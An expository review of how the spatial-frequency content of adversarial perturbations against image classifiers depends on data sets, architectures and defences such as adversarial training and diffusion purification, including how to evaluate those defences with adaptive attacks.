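# Frequency content of adversarial perturbations and how defences respond to it

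## Spatial frequency, adversarial perturbations and the main defences

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually a small one, that makes an image classifier err. The classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. A perturbation may make it label a photograph of a cat as a truck, although a person comparing the two versions sees the same cat. The perturbation is the attacked image minus the original, so it is also an array of pixel values and can be analysed with the same tools as an image.

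Spatial frequency measures how quickly pixel values vary across an image. Smooth shading, such as a sky that darkens towards one corner, has low spatial frequency, while pixel-to-pixel noise has high spatial frequency. Most adversarial perturbations mix the two, and the mixture matters because common defences affect some frequencies more than others. Blurring an image, for example, removes fine noise but leaves shading almost untouched.

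The frequencies that adversarial attacks use vary with the data set, but many researchers came to think of the perturbations as high-frequency noise. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trace this belief to two observations. People generally cannot see the perturbations, which suggested fine detail, and early defences that blurred or compressed the image had some success, which seemed to confirm it. Maiya and colleagues consider the inference a fallacy. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes.

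### Size budgets and the search within them

An attacker free to change anything could paste in a picture of a truck, and the classifier would be right to call it one. Researchers therefore fix a budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the allowed set as all valid images within distance ε of the original; any member of that set that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example. Two distances dominate the literature. For a perturbation δ with entries δᵢ, they are

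‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

An ℓ∞ budget caps the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ2 budget caps the perturbation's total energy, the sum of its squared entries, but lets the attacker concentrate that energy in a few pixels or spread it across the image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image, and 0.5 for ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget allows a larger total change, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32×32 pixels in three colours). Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm (the square root of its energy) of about 1.74, three and a half times the ℓ2 budget.

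Norm-bounded attacks keep the size of the perturbation under a set cap. Semantic attacks plausibly change colour, lighting, geometry or content, without a tight cap on the size of the change.

The standard search procedure for norm-bounded attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its ℓ∞ version as

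xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct class and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same small amount α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that ends up more than ε from the original. Repeating the step tens or hundreds of times gives the attacked image. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its energy exceeds the budget.

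The loss has many local peaks inside the allowed set, and PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better peaks.

That holds only where the gradients are informative and the settings suit the model. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons for PGD to fail. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss shrinks to zero when the network is very confident. When they divided one CIFAR-10 model's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, PGD went from an ineffective test to a reasonably accurate one.

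Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and in the worst CIFAR-10 case AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

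Neither procedure has a parameter for frequency. The budget limits the perturbation's size and the loss determines its direction, so its frequency content is a by-product.

### Fourier and cosine transforms

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a greyscale image x of height H and width W (colour images get one transform per channel), it is

X[u, v] = Σₘ Σₙ x[m, n] · e^(−2πi(um/H + vn/W)).

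The indices u and v count how many cycles the wave completes down and across the image. Indices past the halfway point stand for negative frequencies, which are waves running the other way. Each X[u, v] is a complex number whose magnitude is the wave's amplitude and whose angle is its phase, which fixes where the crests fall. Squaring the amplitudes gives the power spectrum, the energy at each frequency. Sliding an image sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, changes the phases but not the power spectrum, so the power spectrum shows how much fine detail an image has but not where it is.

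Much of the work on adversarial perturbations uses a close relative, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which is also the transform inside JPEG compression. For a row of N pixels, the coefficient at frequency k is

g[k] = λₖ Σₙ x[n] · cos((2n + 1)kπ / 2N),

with λ₀ = √(1/N) and λₖ = √(2/N) for every other k. In two dimensions one applies it along the rows and then along the columns. The coefficients are ordinary real numbers, with no separate phase, and k counts half-cycles, so the top-left corner of the coefficient table holds the smoothest patterns. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, note a property on which all the bookkeeping depends: with these scaling factors the DCT preserves ℓ2 size. A perturbation's energy is the same whether one adds it up over pixels or over frequencies, and it makes sense to speak of the percentage that falls in a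 given frequency band, meaning a stated range of frequencies.

The power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the distance from zero frequency, although the exact slope varies from scene to scene. The number of distinct waves between f and 2f grows as f², which cancels the fall, so each doubling of frequency carries about the same energy. White noise, an independent random value at every pixel, has the same expected power at every frequency, so each doubling carries four times the energy of the one below. On a 32×32 image, the frequencies run from 1 to 16 cycles, which is four doublings. If we ignore the corners of the spectrum, the band from 8 to 16 cycles holds about a quarter of a natural image's energy (excluding its average brightness) and about three quarters of white noise's.

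### Eight pixels, and a baseline

Take a row of eight pixels and two perturbations. One adds +ε to every pixel. The other alternates, +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε and so on to the end of the row. Both have ℓ∞ size ε, and both have ℓ2 size √8·ε, about 2.83ε. In the Fourier transform the constant shift has a single non-zero coefficient, at frequency zero. The alternating pattern also has just one, at four cycles per eight pixels, the fastest variation that eight pixels can hold. (In the DCT the constant shift again occupies one coefficient, but the alternating pattern puts 82% of its energy in the top coefficient and scatters the rest, because the cosines do not line up with it exactly.)

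Two perturbations at opposite ends of the frequency spectrum can have the same norm. A norm-bounded attack can be low-frequency, meaning its perturbation lies wholly or mostly at low spatial frequencies, and a semantic attack is not necessarily low-frequency. Perturbations with the same norm can also differ in visibility. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, people can see low-frequency perturbations but not perturbations of the same size without a frequency constraint. They took this as a reason to doubt ℓ∞ as a measure of what people notice.

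Direct measurements of frequency content can also mislead unless they are compared with white noise. If the DCT of a 32×32 image is split into the lowest 16×16 coefficients and the rest, the low block covers half the frequency range in each direction but holds only 256 of the 1,024 coefficients. White noise spreads its energy evenly across the coefficients, so 75% of it falls outside the low block. A perturbation with 75% of its energy outside the block is "mostly high-frequency", but this measure can't distinguish it from white noise. Only a share above 75% would show a preference for high frequencies.

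The white-noise baseline depends on where the boundary between low and high frequencies is set, and this varies widely between papers. For example, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the high-frequency share of an image corruption as the fraction of its energy inside a 27×27 square around the highest Fourier frequency. On a 32×32 image, that square covers 729 of the 1,024 frequencies, so white noise scores 0.71. The white-noise figures below follow from counting coefficients in the same way.

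| Source of the boundary | Low-frequency band | White noise's energy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | frequencies 0–32 of the 64 in an 8×8 DCT block | 52% |
| Yin and colleagues | all Fourier frequencies outside the 27×27 high square, 32×32 image | 29% |
| Half of each axis | lowest 16×16 DCT coefficients, 32×32 image | 25% |
| Sharma and colleagues | lowest 128×128 DCT coefficients, 299×299 image | 18% |
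| Guo and colleagues | lowest eighth of the DCT range in each direction | 1.6% |

Yin and colleagues call a corruption high- or low-frequency relative to the spectrum of natural images. By that standard, white noise is strongly high-frequency. A perturbation with half its energy between 8 and 16 cycles would be smoother than white noise but grainier than a photograph, so either label, low-frequency or high-frequency, would be fair if the writer states the comparison.

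### Adversarial training, fixed filters and diffusion purifiers

Adversarial training teaches the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues set it up as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of allowed perturbations and E an average over images x with labels y. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss (the inner maximum), and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those attacked images (the outer minimum). Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% robust accuracy against their strongest attack, and the claim has held up, since AutoAttack later lowered a reported 47.04% only to 44.04%. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (May 2026) still call adversarial training the dominant empirical defence. They list its drawbacks as longer training, often some loss of accuracy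 on clean images, and robustness tied to the kind of perturbation used in training. The last drawback matters for frequency because the inner attack determines which perturbations the network is trained on.

A fixed filter applies the same predetermined operation to every input without changing the classifier. Gaussian blur and median smoothing reduce local variation, while JPEG compression stores high-frequency DCT coefficients coarsely or drops them. Guo and colleagues observe that many defences of this type work as low-pass filters, keeping low frequencies and removing high ones. Removing low frequencies instead is hardly practical, because they carry so much of what identifies an object. High frequencies also contain useful information. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on heavily filtered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes in its standard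 benchmark. Accuracy stayed above 30% when only blobs of colour remained, and reached 50% on high-frequency residues that people can barely see. A low-pass filter therefore discards information that the classifier could have used, along with whatever part of the perturbation lies in the same band.

A purifier also processes the input before classification, but it tries to reconstruct a clean image. The diffusion purifier of Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, known as DiffPure, relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. It first mixes the attacked image xₐ with white Gaussian noise z,

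x(τ) = √a · xₐ + √(1 − a) · z,

where a shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the stopping time τ grows. The diffusion model then runs backwards from τ to zero and produces a noise-free image for an ordinary classifier. Nie and colleagues proved that the added noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily closer together, which favours a large τ. They also derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and this limit grows with τ: too much noise erases the object along with the perturbation. The best setting lies somewhere between. Because the noise is white and images are not, the purifier does not affect all frequencies equally.

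DiffPure needs no adversarial images for training and works with an existing classifier. Its purification is random, so purifying the same input twice gives slightly different images, which the classifier sometimes labels differently. This randomness makes its robustness hard to measure.

### Adaptive attacks and averaging over randomness

An attack computed against the bare classifier provides little evidence of how robust the classifier is with a purifier in front. Testing that requires an adaptive attack, one computed against the whole defended system, including its preprocessing and randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven appeared strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design deprived attackers of a usable gradient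 without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that took this into account defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Where a filter has no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues run it normally in the forward direction and substitute a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient. A filter that returns nearly the image it receives can be approximated by no change at all. Randomness calls for averaging. If t is the random transformation and f the classifier's output, then

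∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

so the gradient of the average outcome equals the average of the gradients over many random draws. The name for this is expectation over transformation (EOT). A gradient from one draw fits one particular sample of noise, and the defence will draw a different sample next time. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step for randomised defences.

Exact gradients are also hard to compute for diffusion purifiers, because rebuilding an image takes many passes through a large network and storing them all needs a great deal of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided the storage with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead differentiated directly through a shortened version of the purification. With PGD and EOT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255,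 DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% under adjoint gradients and 46.84% under Lee and Kim's. AutoAttack, the strongest routine test for ordinary classifiers, was less effective here than Lee and Kim's attack, leaving robust accuracy at 63.60%.

Even a good attack can get a misleading score if the tester purifies the final image only once. Suppose an attacked image fools the system in 30% of purifications. A single trial records the defence as successful seven times out of ten, yet an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, raised this resubmission risk, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, call the single-trial protocol statistically invalid. Kassis and colleagues average up to 128 gradients per step on CIFAR-10 and classify many purified copies. When a single misclassified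 copy counts as a successful attack, they find robust accuracy below 17.19%. They also propose taking a majority vote over the copies as a fairer way to use the defence, which restores part of the lost robustness against norm-bounded attacks.

The two groups disagree about plain averaging. Wang and colleagues argue that a global average blends gradients that point in different directions, and they concentrate their attack on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues found errors in the gradient code of earlier work, including DiffHammer, and report that standard attacks do better than specialised ones once these errors are corrected. They argue that a correct gradient passes through the diffusion model, which is itself a neural network with exploitable errors, and steers it towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The corrected experiments support Kassis and colleagues, at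 least for the purifiers they tested. The same difficulty arises with newer purifiers that optimise the image in an inner loop. Wesego and Rooshenas found that robustness was severely overestimated when the attack did not differentiate properly through that loop.

Errors of this kind can be mistaken for frequency effects. If a faulty gradient makes a purifier look strong against ordinary PGD, and a low-frequency attack with accurate gradients then breaks it, the difference may come entirely from the gradients rather than from the smoothness of the perturbation. A fair comparison between frequency bands needs the same gradient code, number of random draws and scoring rule for each band.

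## Which frequencies gradient attacks use, and why the data set matters

Researchers who call an attack high-frequency may have measured the perturbation's energy at each frequency, the size of the model's gradient at each frequency, or the damage from an attack restricted to one frequency band. Papers often treat these measurements as interchangeable. They nearly are for a linear classifier, but for a neural network they can give different results.

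### Energy, gradient and margin

Take a classifier that computes a score w · x and chooses between two classes by its sign. The DCT preserves lengths, so we can write the weights w and the image x in frequency coefficients instead of pixels. The gradient of the score is then w itself. Among all perturbations of a given ℓ2 size, the one that changes the score most points along w, so its energy at frequency k is proportional to wₖ². An attacker who may use only a band S needs a perturbation of size

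|w · x| / ‖w_S‖₂

to reach the decision boundary, where w_S is the part of w inside the band. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, call this distance the margin in S. A band with large weights has a large gradient, receives most of the perturbation's energy and has a small margin, so all three measurements point the same way.

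In practice, the spectrum of the perturbations only loosely matches the spectrum of the gradients. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared the two for seven architectures trained on CIFAR-10, each in a linear and a nonlinear version. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both spectra rank the frequencies in the same order, ranged from 0.24 to 0.50. It was no higher than 0.35 for the linear versions, even though their gradients do not depend on the image. Ortega Caro and colleagues explain the gap by the fact that an attack can succeed using a few of the features that a model has learned.

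The sign step in ℓ∞ attacks probably contributes as well. If the gradient is a single smooth wave, its sign is a square wave, which keeps 81% of its energy at the original frequency and puts the rest at higher odd multiples of it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their own band-limited attack leaks energy outside the band in this way, because it takes the sign after selecting the band. Their ℓ2 version has no sign step, so it stays inside the band.

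Confusion also arises over whether to measure a perturbation's power on its own or relative to the image's. Yin and colleagues judge corruptions against the spectrum of natural images, which is reasonable but changes which frequencies seem to dominate. Natural images have a 1/f² power spectrum, so dividing by it multiplies the perturbation's power at each frequency by f². The table shows two perturbations across a 32×32 image, with every column scaled to 1 at one cycle per image.

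| Cycles per image | Image power | Flat perturbation, relative to image | Perturbation falling as 1/f | The same, relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/64 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 16 | 1/256 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 |

Relative to the picture's power, a perturbation with equal power at every frequency is 256 times stronger at the finest frequencies than at the coarsest. If the perturbation's power drops sixteenfold from coarse to fine, it is still sixteen times stronger at the finest frequencies by this measure. The ratio shows where the perturbation far exceeds the picture's own content, while the perturbation's power alone shows how much of it a filter would remove.

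### Why weak frequencies can attract an attack

The small power of images at high frequencies can itself push an attack there. Suppose that an image consists of independent coefficients, and that coefficient k follows a bell curve with mean +μₖ in one class and −μₖ in the other, with the same standard deviation σₖ in both. The logarithm of the probability ratio between the classes is

Σₖ [ (xₖ + μₖ)² − (xₖ − μₖ)² ] / 2σₖ² = Σₖ 2μₖxₖ / σₖ².

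The best classifier is therefore linear, with weights proportional to μₖ/σₖ².

As an example, let μ = σ = 1 at a low frequency and μ = σ = 0.1 at a high one. The classes lie two standard deviations apart at both, so the two coefficients are equally informative. Either alone would classify 84% of images correctly, and the two together 92%. But the weights are 1/1² = 1 for the low frequency and 0.1/0.1² = 10 for the high one, so the best ℓ2 perturbation divides its energy 1 to 100, with about 99% in the high frequency.

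The margins differ by the same factor of ten as the weights. An image at its class mean has a score of 1·1 + 10·0.1 = 2. An attacker who can change only the low-frequency coefficient must shift it by 2, while one who can change only the high-frequency coefficient must shift it by 0.2. Either shift moves the coefficient from the mean of its own class to the mean of the other, so both attackers fake the same amount of evidence, but this takes a smaller change at the frequency where images have little energy.

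The weight is the product (μₖ/σₖ) · (1/σₖ), where the first factor measures how informative a frequency is and the second how weak it is. In natural images σₖ falls roughly as 1/f, so 1/σₖ rises as f. If every frequency were equally informative, the perturbation's power would rise as f², and about 94% of its energy on a 32×32 image would lie between 8 and 16 cycles, against 75% for white noise. If μₖ/σₖ instead fell as 1/f, the perturbation would have the spectrum of white noise, and if it fell faster, the perturbation would have more power at low frequencies. On this model, the data set matters because it determines how quickly class information declines as frequency rises.

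The formula describes a classifier that has finished learning. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse a linear classifier after a single gradient step from zero weights. Its weights are the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and on average that sum is proportional to μ. In the two-frequency example, the weights would be 1 and 0.1, and 99% of the best perturbation's energy would be in the low frequency. Longer training moves the energy to the high frequency. Real networks are nonlinear and image coefficients are not independent, so we can use the model to suggest a mechanism but not to predict percentages.

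### CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues compared data sets using the same standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer classes. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two. During a PGD attack, they computed the derivative of the model's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, took its DCT and averaged the result over the validation images. They numbered the 64 frequencies of an 8×8 DCT block from 0, the smoothest, to 63.

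Normally trained CIFAR-10 models had their large gradients towards the high frequencies, while TinyImageNet and ImageNet models had theirs in the low and middle range. The pattern held for VGG-16, another convolutional network, and for an ℓ2 attack. Maiya and colleagues displayed these maps with histogram equalisation, which exaggerates small differences, so the maps show which frequencies had larger gradients more reliably than how much larger those gradients were.

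They then attacked one frequency at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attacks at higher frequencies did more damage to the normally trained model, in line with the gradients. This agreement matters because accuracy under these attacks is measured separately from the gradients.

In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues tested which frequencies networks need in order to learn. They set randomly chosen frequencies of the input to zero during training, then tested on intact images. They trained 36 models per data set, one for each combination of four 16-frequency bands and nine dropping rates. Dropping 90% of the lowest band (frequencies 0–15) reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, about 10% on TinyImageNet and about 35% on ImageNet. Very high dropping rates in the highest band (48–63) had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. So CIFAR-10 networks, unlike ImageNet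 networks, can learn most of what they need from finer detail.

Image size complicates the comparison. Frequencies in an 8×8 block measure variation per pixel, and the lowest band reaches roughly two cycles per eight pixels. That is 8 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image but 56 across a 224-pixel ImageNet image, enough to draw most objects in recognisable detail. Image size alone should therefore make losing the band hurt more on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues checked the gradient maps by retraining on shrunken ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, and they attribute the difference to the data sets. They did not repeat the dropping experiment at a common size, so part of the gap between 2% and 35% may come from resolution.

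### Swapping the low and high frequencies

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in many ways besides their spectra, so comparing them can't establish what causes the difference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues instead changed the data directly. They measured margins with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the decision, and confined it to equal-sized blocks of DCT coefficients, from the smoothest patterns to the finest.

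They first tested the idea on synthetic data in which one direction out of 100 identified the class and the rest held noise. A ten-layer network had a median margin of 2.50 along the informative direction and 12.36 across all the others combined. Randomly chosen subspaces hide this contrast because they mix informative and uninformative directions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a random basis gave similar margins in every subspace. The differences that appear in the DCT basis therefore suggest that spatial frequency corresponds fairly well to the features the networks use.

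On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were close to uniform. For a linear model, uniform margins would imply perturbations with a white-noise spectrum, a weaker result than the high-frequency bias in Maiya and colleagues' maps. Both groups still find CIFAR-10 models more sensitive to fine detail than ImageNet models.

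Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the DCT table of every image horizontally and vertically, which swapped the smoothest pattern with the finest. The reversed images look like noise to a person but contain the same information. When new networks were trained on them, the margins for MNIST and ImageNet reversed too, with the small ones now at high frequencies. The architectures were unchanged, so a built-in preference for certain frequencies cannot explain the original margins.

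The reversal was not exact, however, and ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 68.12% when it was trained on the reversed images. That training stopped after 68 of 90 planned epochs (passes through the data), which may account for some of the loss. The rest could be due to the architecture being better suited to ordinary images.

On CIFAR-10, the margins are nearly uniform across frequencies, so reversing them would change little. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore used a different test, keeping only the lowest 16×16 DCT coefficients of the training images. A network trained on these filtered images had large margins at high frequencies, where a network trained on the full images had small ones. A network already trained on the full images also became insensitive to high frequencies after a few more epochs on the filtered ones. It had evidently been using high-frequency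 features, and it stopped when the training data no longer contained them.

The accuracy figures fit this interpretation. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, scored 93.03% after ordinary training, and when trained only on filtered images it still scored 89.67% on the original test set. But the network with ordinary training scored only 27.45% on filtered images. High frequencies added little to the accuracy a network could reach, but a network that had learned to use them lost most of its accuracy when they were removed.

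The reversal did appear on CIFAR-10 under adversarial training. The perturbations generated during training had their energy at low frequencies for ordinary images and at high frequencies for reversed ones, and the margins reversed as well. This is the clearest evidence that the data can change which frequencies an attack uses, although it comes from adversarially trained networks rather than ordinary ones.

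### Class information in fine detail

A correlation between the fine detail of images and their labels could explain why the data set affects which frequencies an attack uses. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) propose such a correlation in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. People ignore this detail, but a network trained only to reduce its loss can learn to use it. They illustrate this with eight CIFAR-10 images, each split into a low- and a high-frequency part at a Fourier radius of 12. ResNet-18 classified the high-frequency parts correctly, although a person can hardly make them out, and misclassified the low-frequency parts, which look almost the same as the originals.

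They turn this into a formal argument. Suppose a person gives an image and its low-frequency version the same label, but the network does not. If the attack budget exceeds the distance between the two versions, the low-frequency version is an adversarial example, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. The argument is sound, but it applies only to such images and to budgets large enough to remove all the fine detail.

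Wang and colleagues also trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on complete images, with results that seem to undercut the proposal:

| Fourier radius of the split | Test accuracy, trained on low frequencies | Test accuracy, trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy. They conclude that low-frequency features generalise much better, but the test is unfair to the high-frequency networks, which were not trained on images with strong low-frequency content. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass CIFAR-10 images and tested it on each kind separately. It classified 57.29% of test images correctly from the highest-frequency 16×16 coefficients alone, so the fine detail of CIFAR-10 contains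 class information that carries over to new images.

The order in which a network learns frequencies supports the linear model. After one epoch, Wang and colleagues' network correctly classified about 40% of the training images from the frequencies within radius 4, and it learned higher frequencies later. When they shuffled the labels at random, so that low frequencies no longer predicted them, the network no longer favoured low frequencies early in training.

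High-frequency features do not account for all of a network's vulnerability, though. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding each weight's eight neighbours to it, which weakens the response to fine detail. Accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%.

### The bias of local convolutions

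A network may not learn to use all the useful information in its data. Ordinary MNIST networks have large margins at high frequencies, which suggests that they ignore those frequencies. But when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest 14×14 coefficients from the digits, ResNet-18 learned to classify what remained with 98.71% accuracy, so the higher frequencies do contain enough information to tell most digits apart.

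Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that a network's architecture influences which frequencies an attack uses. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, often three pixels wide, across the whole image. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a narrow filter cannot select a narrow range of frequencies. For example, a plain three-pixel average still passes a third of the amplitude at the highest frequency. Weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 block that frequency but pass half of the amplitude at half that frequency. A filter as wide as the image could pass a single frequency and block the rest. Ortega Caro and colleagues prove that narrowing the filters in linear convolutional networks moves energy in the learned weights towards high frequencies, and they observe a stronger shift in deeper networks.

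Their experiments show that the bias towards high-frequency perturbations needs convolutional filters that are both narrow and shared across the image. On CIFAR-10, networks with such filters had perturbations with the most high-frequency energy. Networks with equally narrow filters but independent weights at each position had less, particularly when deep. Networks with full-width convolutions didn't show the same high-frequency concentration either.

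Ortega Caro and colleagues tested this more directly by adding a faint class-specific pattern to one ring of the Fourier spectrum in the training and test images, then training linear networks on them. Without the pattern, such networks reach about 41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or somewhat less. They adjusted the pattern's strength to each ring's signal-to-noise ratio, which made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one.

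| Linear network, three layers | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow shared filters | 100.0% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Narrow filters, not shared | 100.0% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Full-width shared filters | 100.0% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Fully connected | 100.0% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

This resembles the Gaussian example, in which a weak coefficient can be as informative as a strong one. The best linear classifier would use the weak coefficient, and any of these networks can represent a linear classifier, but only the one with narrow shared filters reliably found the high-frequency signal. The formula μ/σ² thus describes the best linear classifier, which ordinary training may not reach, and the architecture affects how close training gets.

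The bias still depends on the data set. The differences between architectures reappeared on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images similar to CIFAR-10's, but not on MNIST. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that the architecture and the data set interact. This is compatible with Maiya and colleagues' results. Both networks they compared across data sets were convolutional, so the data explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Local convolutions explain part of the lean towards high frequencies within CIFAR-10.

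### Attacks confined to one band of ImageNet

A 2024 experiment by Zhang, Luo and colleagues seems at first to contradict the finding that ImageNet models are most sensitive at low frequencies. Their paper, *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, introduced F-PGD, a version of PGD that removes all frequencies outside a chosen band from the gradient before taking the sign. They attacked MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network with a clean accuracy of about 73% on ImageNet, in frequency rings of equal width. They also trained a fresh copy of the network on each ring alone.

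| Band (cycles per image) | Frequencies in it, relative to the lowest band | Accuracy of the ordinary network when attacked in the band | Clean accuracy after training on the band alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1 | 17.5% | 58.6% |
| 15–30 | 3 | 4.8% | 59.3% |
| 30–45 | 5 | 5.2% | 59.8% |
| 45–60 | 7 | 5.1% | 59.5% |
| 60–75 | 9 | 3.6% | 58.7% |
| 75–90 | 11 | 3.0% | 57.6% |
| 90–105 | 13 | 3.9% | 56.2% |
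| 105–120 | under 15 | 6.8% | 52.8% |

The lowest band looks like the hardest to attack partly because it is by far the smallest. The relative sizes in the table follow from geometry, since a ring's area grows with its radius. The lowest band contains about 1.4% of the frequencies in a 224×224 image, and an attack on those alone took accuracy from 73% to 17.5%. The band from 90 to 105 cycles has thirteen times as many frequencies, but attacking it lowers accuracy by only another 14 points. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the advantage of larger bands by comparing blocks of equal size, and found the smallest margins at low frequencies. The two results are consistent because low frequencies on ImageNet are individually more sensitive than high ones, but there are fewer of them.

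Zhang and colleagues show that the sign step and the clipping to the allowed range put energy outside the chosen band, so some of the low-frequency attack's success probably comes from higher frequencies. They built a second version without either step, which stays within its band but produces more visible changes at low frequencies.

Their retrained networks reached at least 52.8% accuracy on every band up to 120 cycles, with little difference between bands, so each band contains useful class information. The ordinary network uses this information poorly. It classified 11.4% of images correctly from frequencies 0 to 15 alone, and fewer than 0.5% from any higher band alone. It seems to use fine detail mainly to refine a judgement based on coarse shape. For example, given only the low frequencies of some images from six neighbouring ImageNet classes, including several kinds of spider, networks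 assigned all the images to one class, then classified them correctly as higher frequencies were restored. Zhang and colleagues infer that high-frequency features prevail when they conflict with low-frequency ones.

Restricting a network to low frequencies did not make it robust. The copy trained on 0–15 cycles kept 0.3% accuracy when attacked within that band, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. An attack on all the other frequencies, which this copy had never seen in training, reduced its accuracy to zero. This result conflicts with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding on CIFAR-10, where networks became insensitive to frequencies missing from the training data. Leakage back into the low band could explain the conflict, as could the different data set and norm, but neither experiment settles the question.

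### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and computes how they relate to each other, so it relies much less on local convolutions. If local convolutions are part of the reason attacks favour high frequencies, attacks on transformers should use lower frequencies. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy, about 80%. Perturbations for all three transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18, and smaller patches gave higher-frequency perturbations.

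The layer that first encodes the patches is a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to each patch. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights instead, the perturbations shifted further towards low frequencies. PGD still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer.

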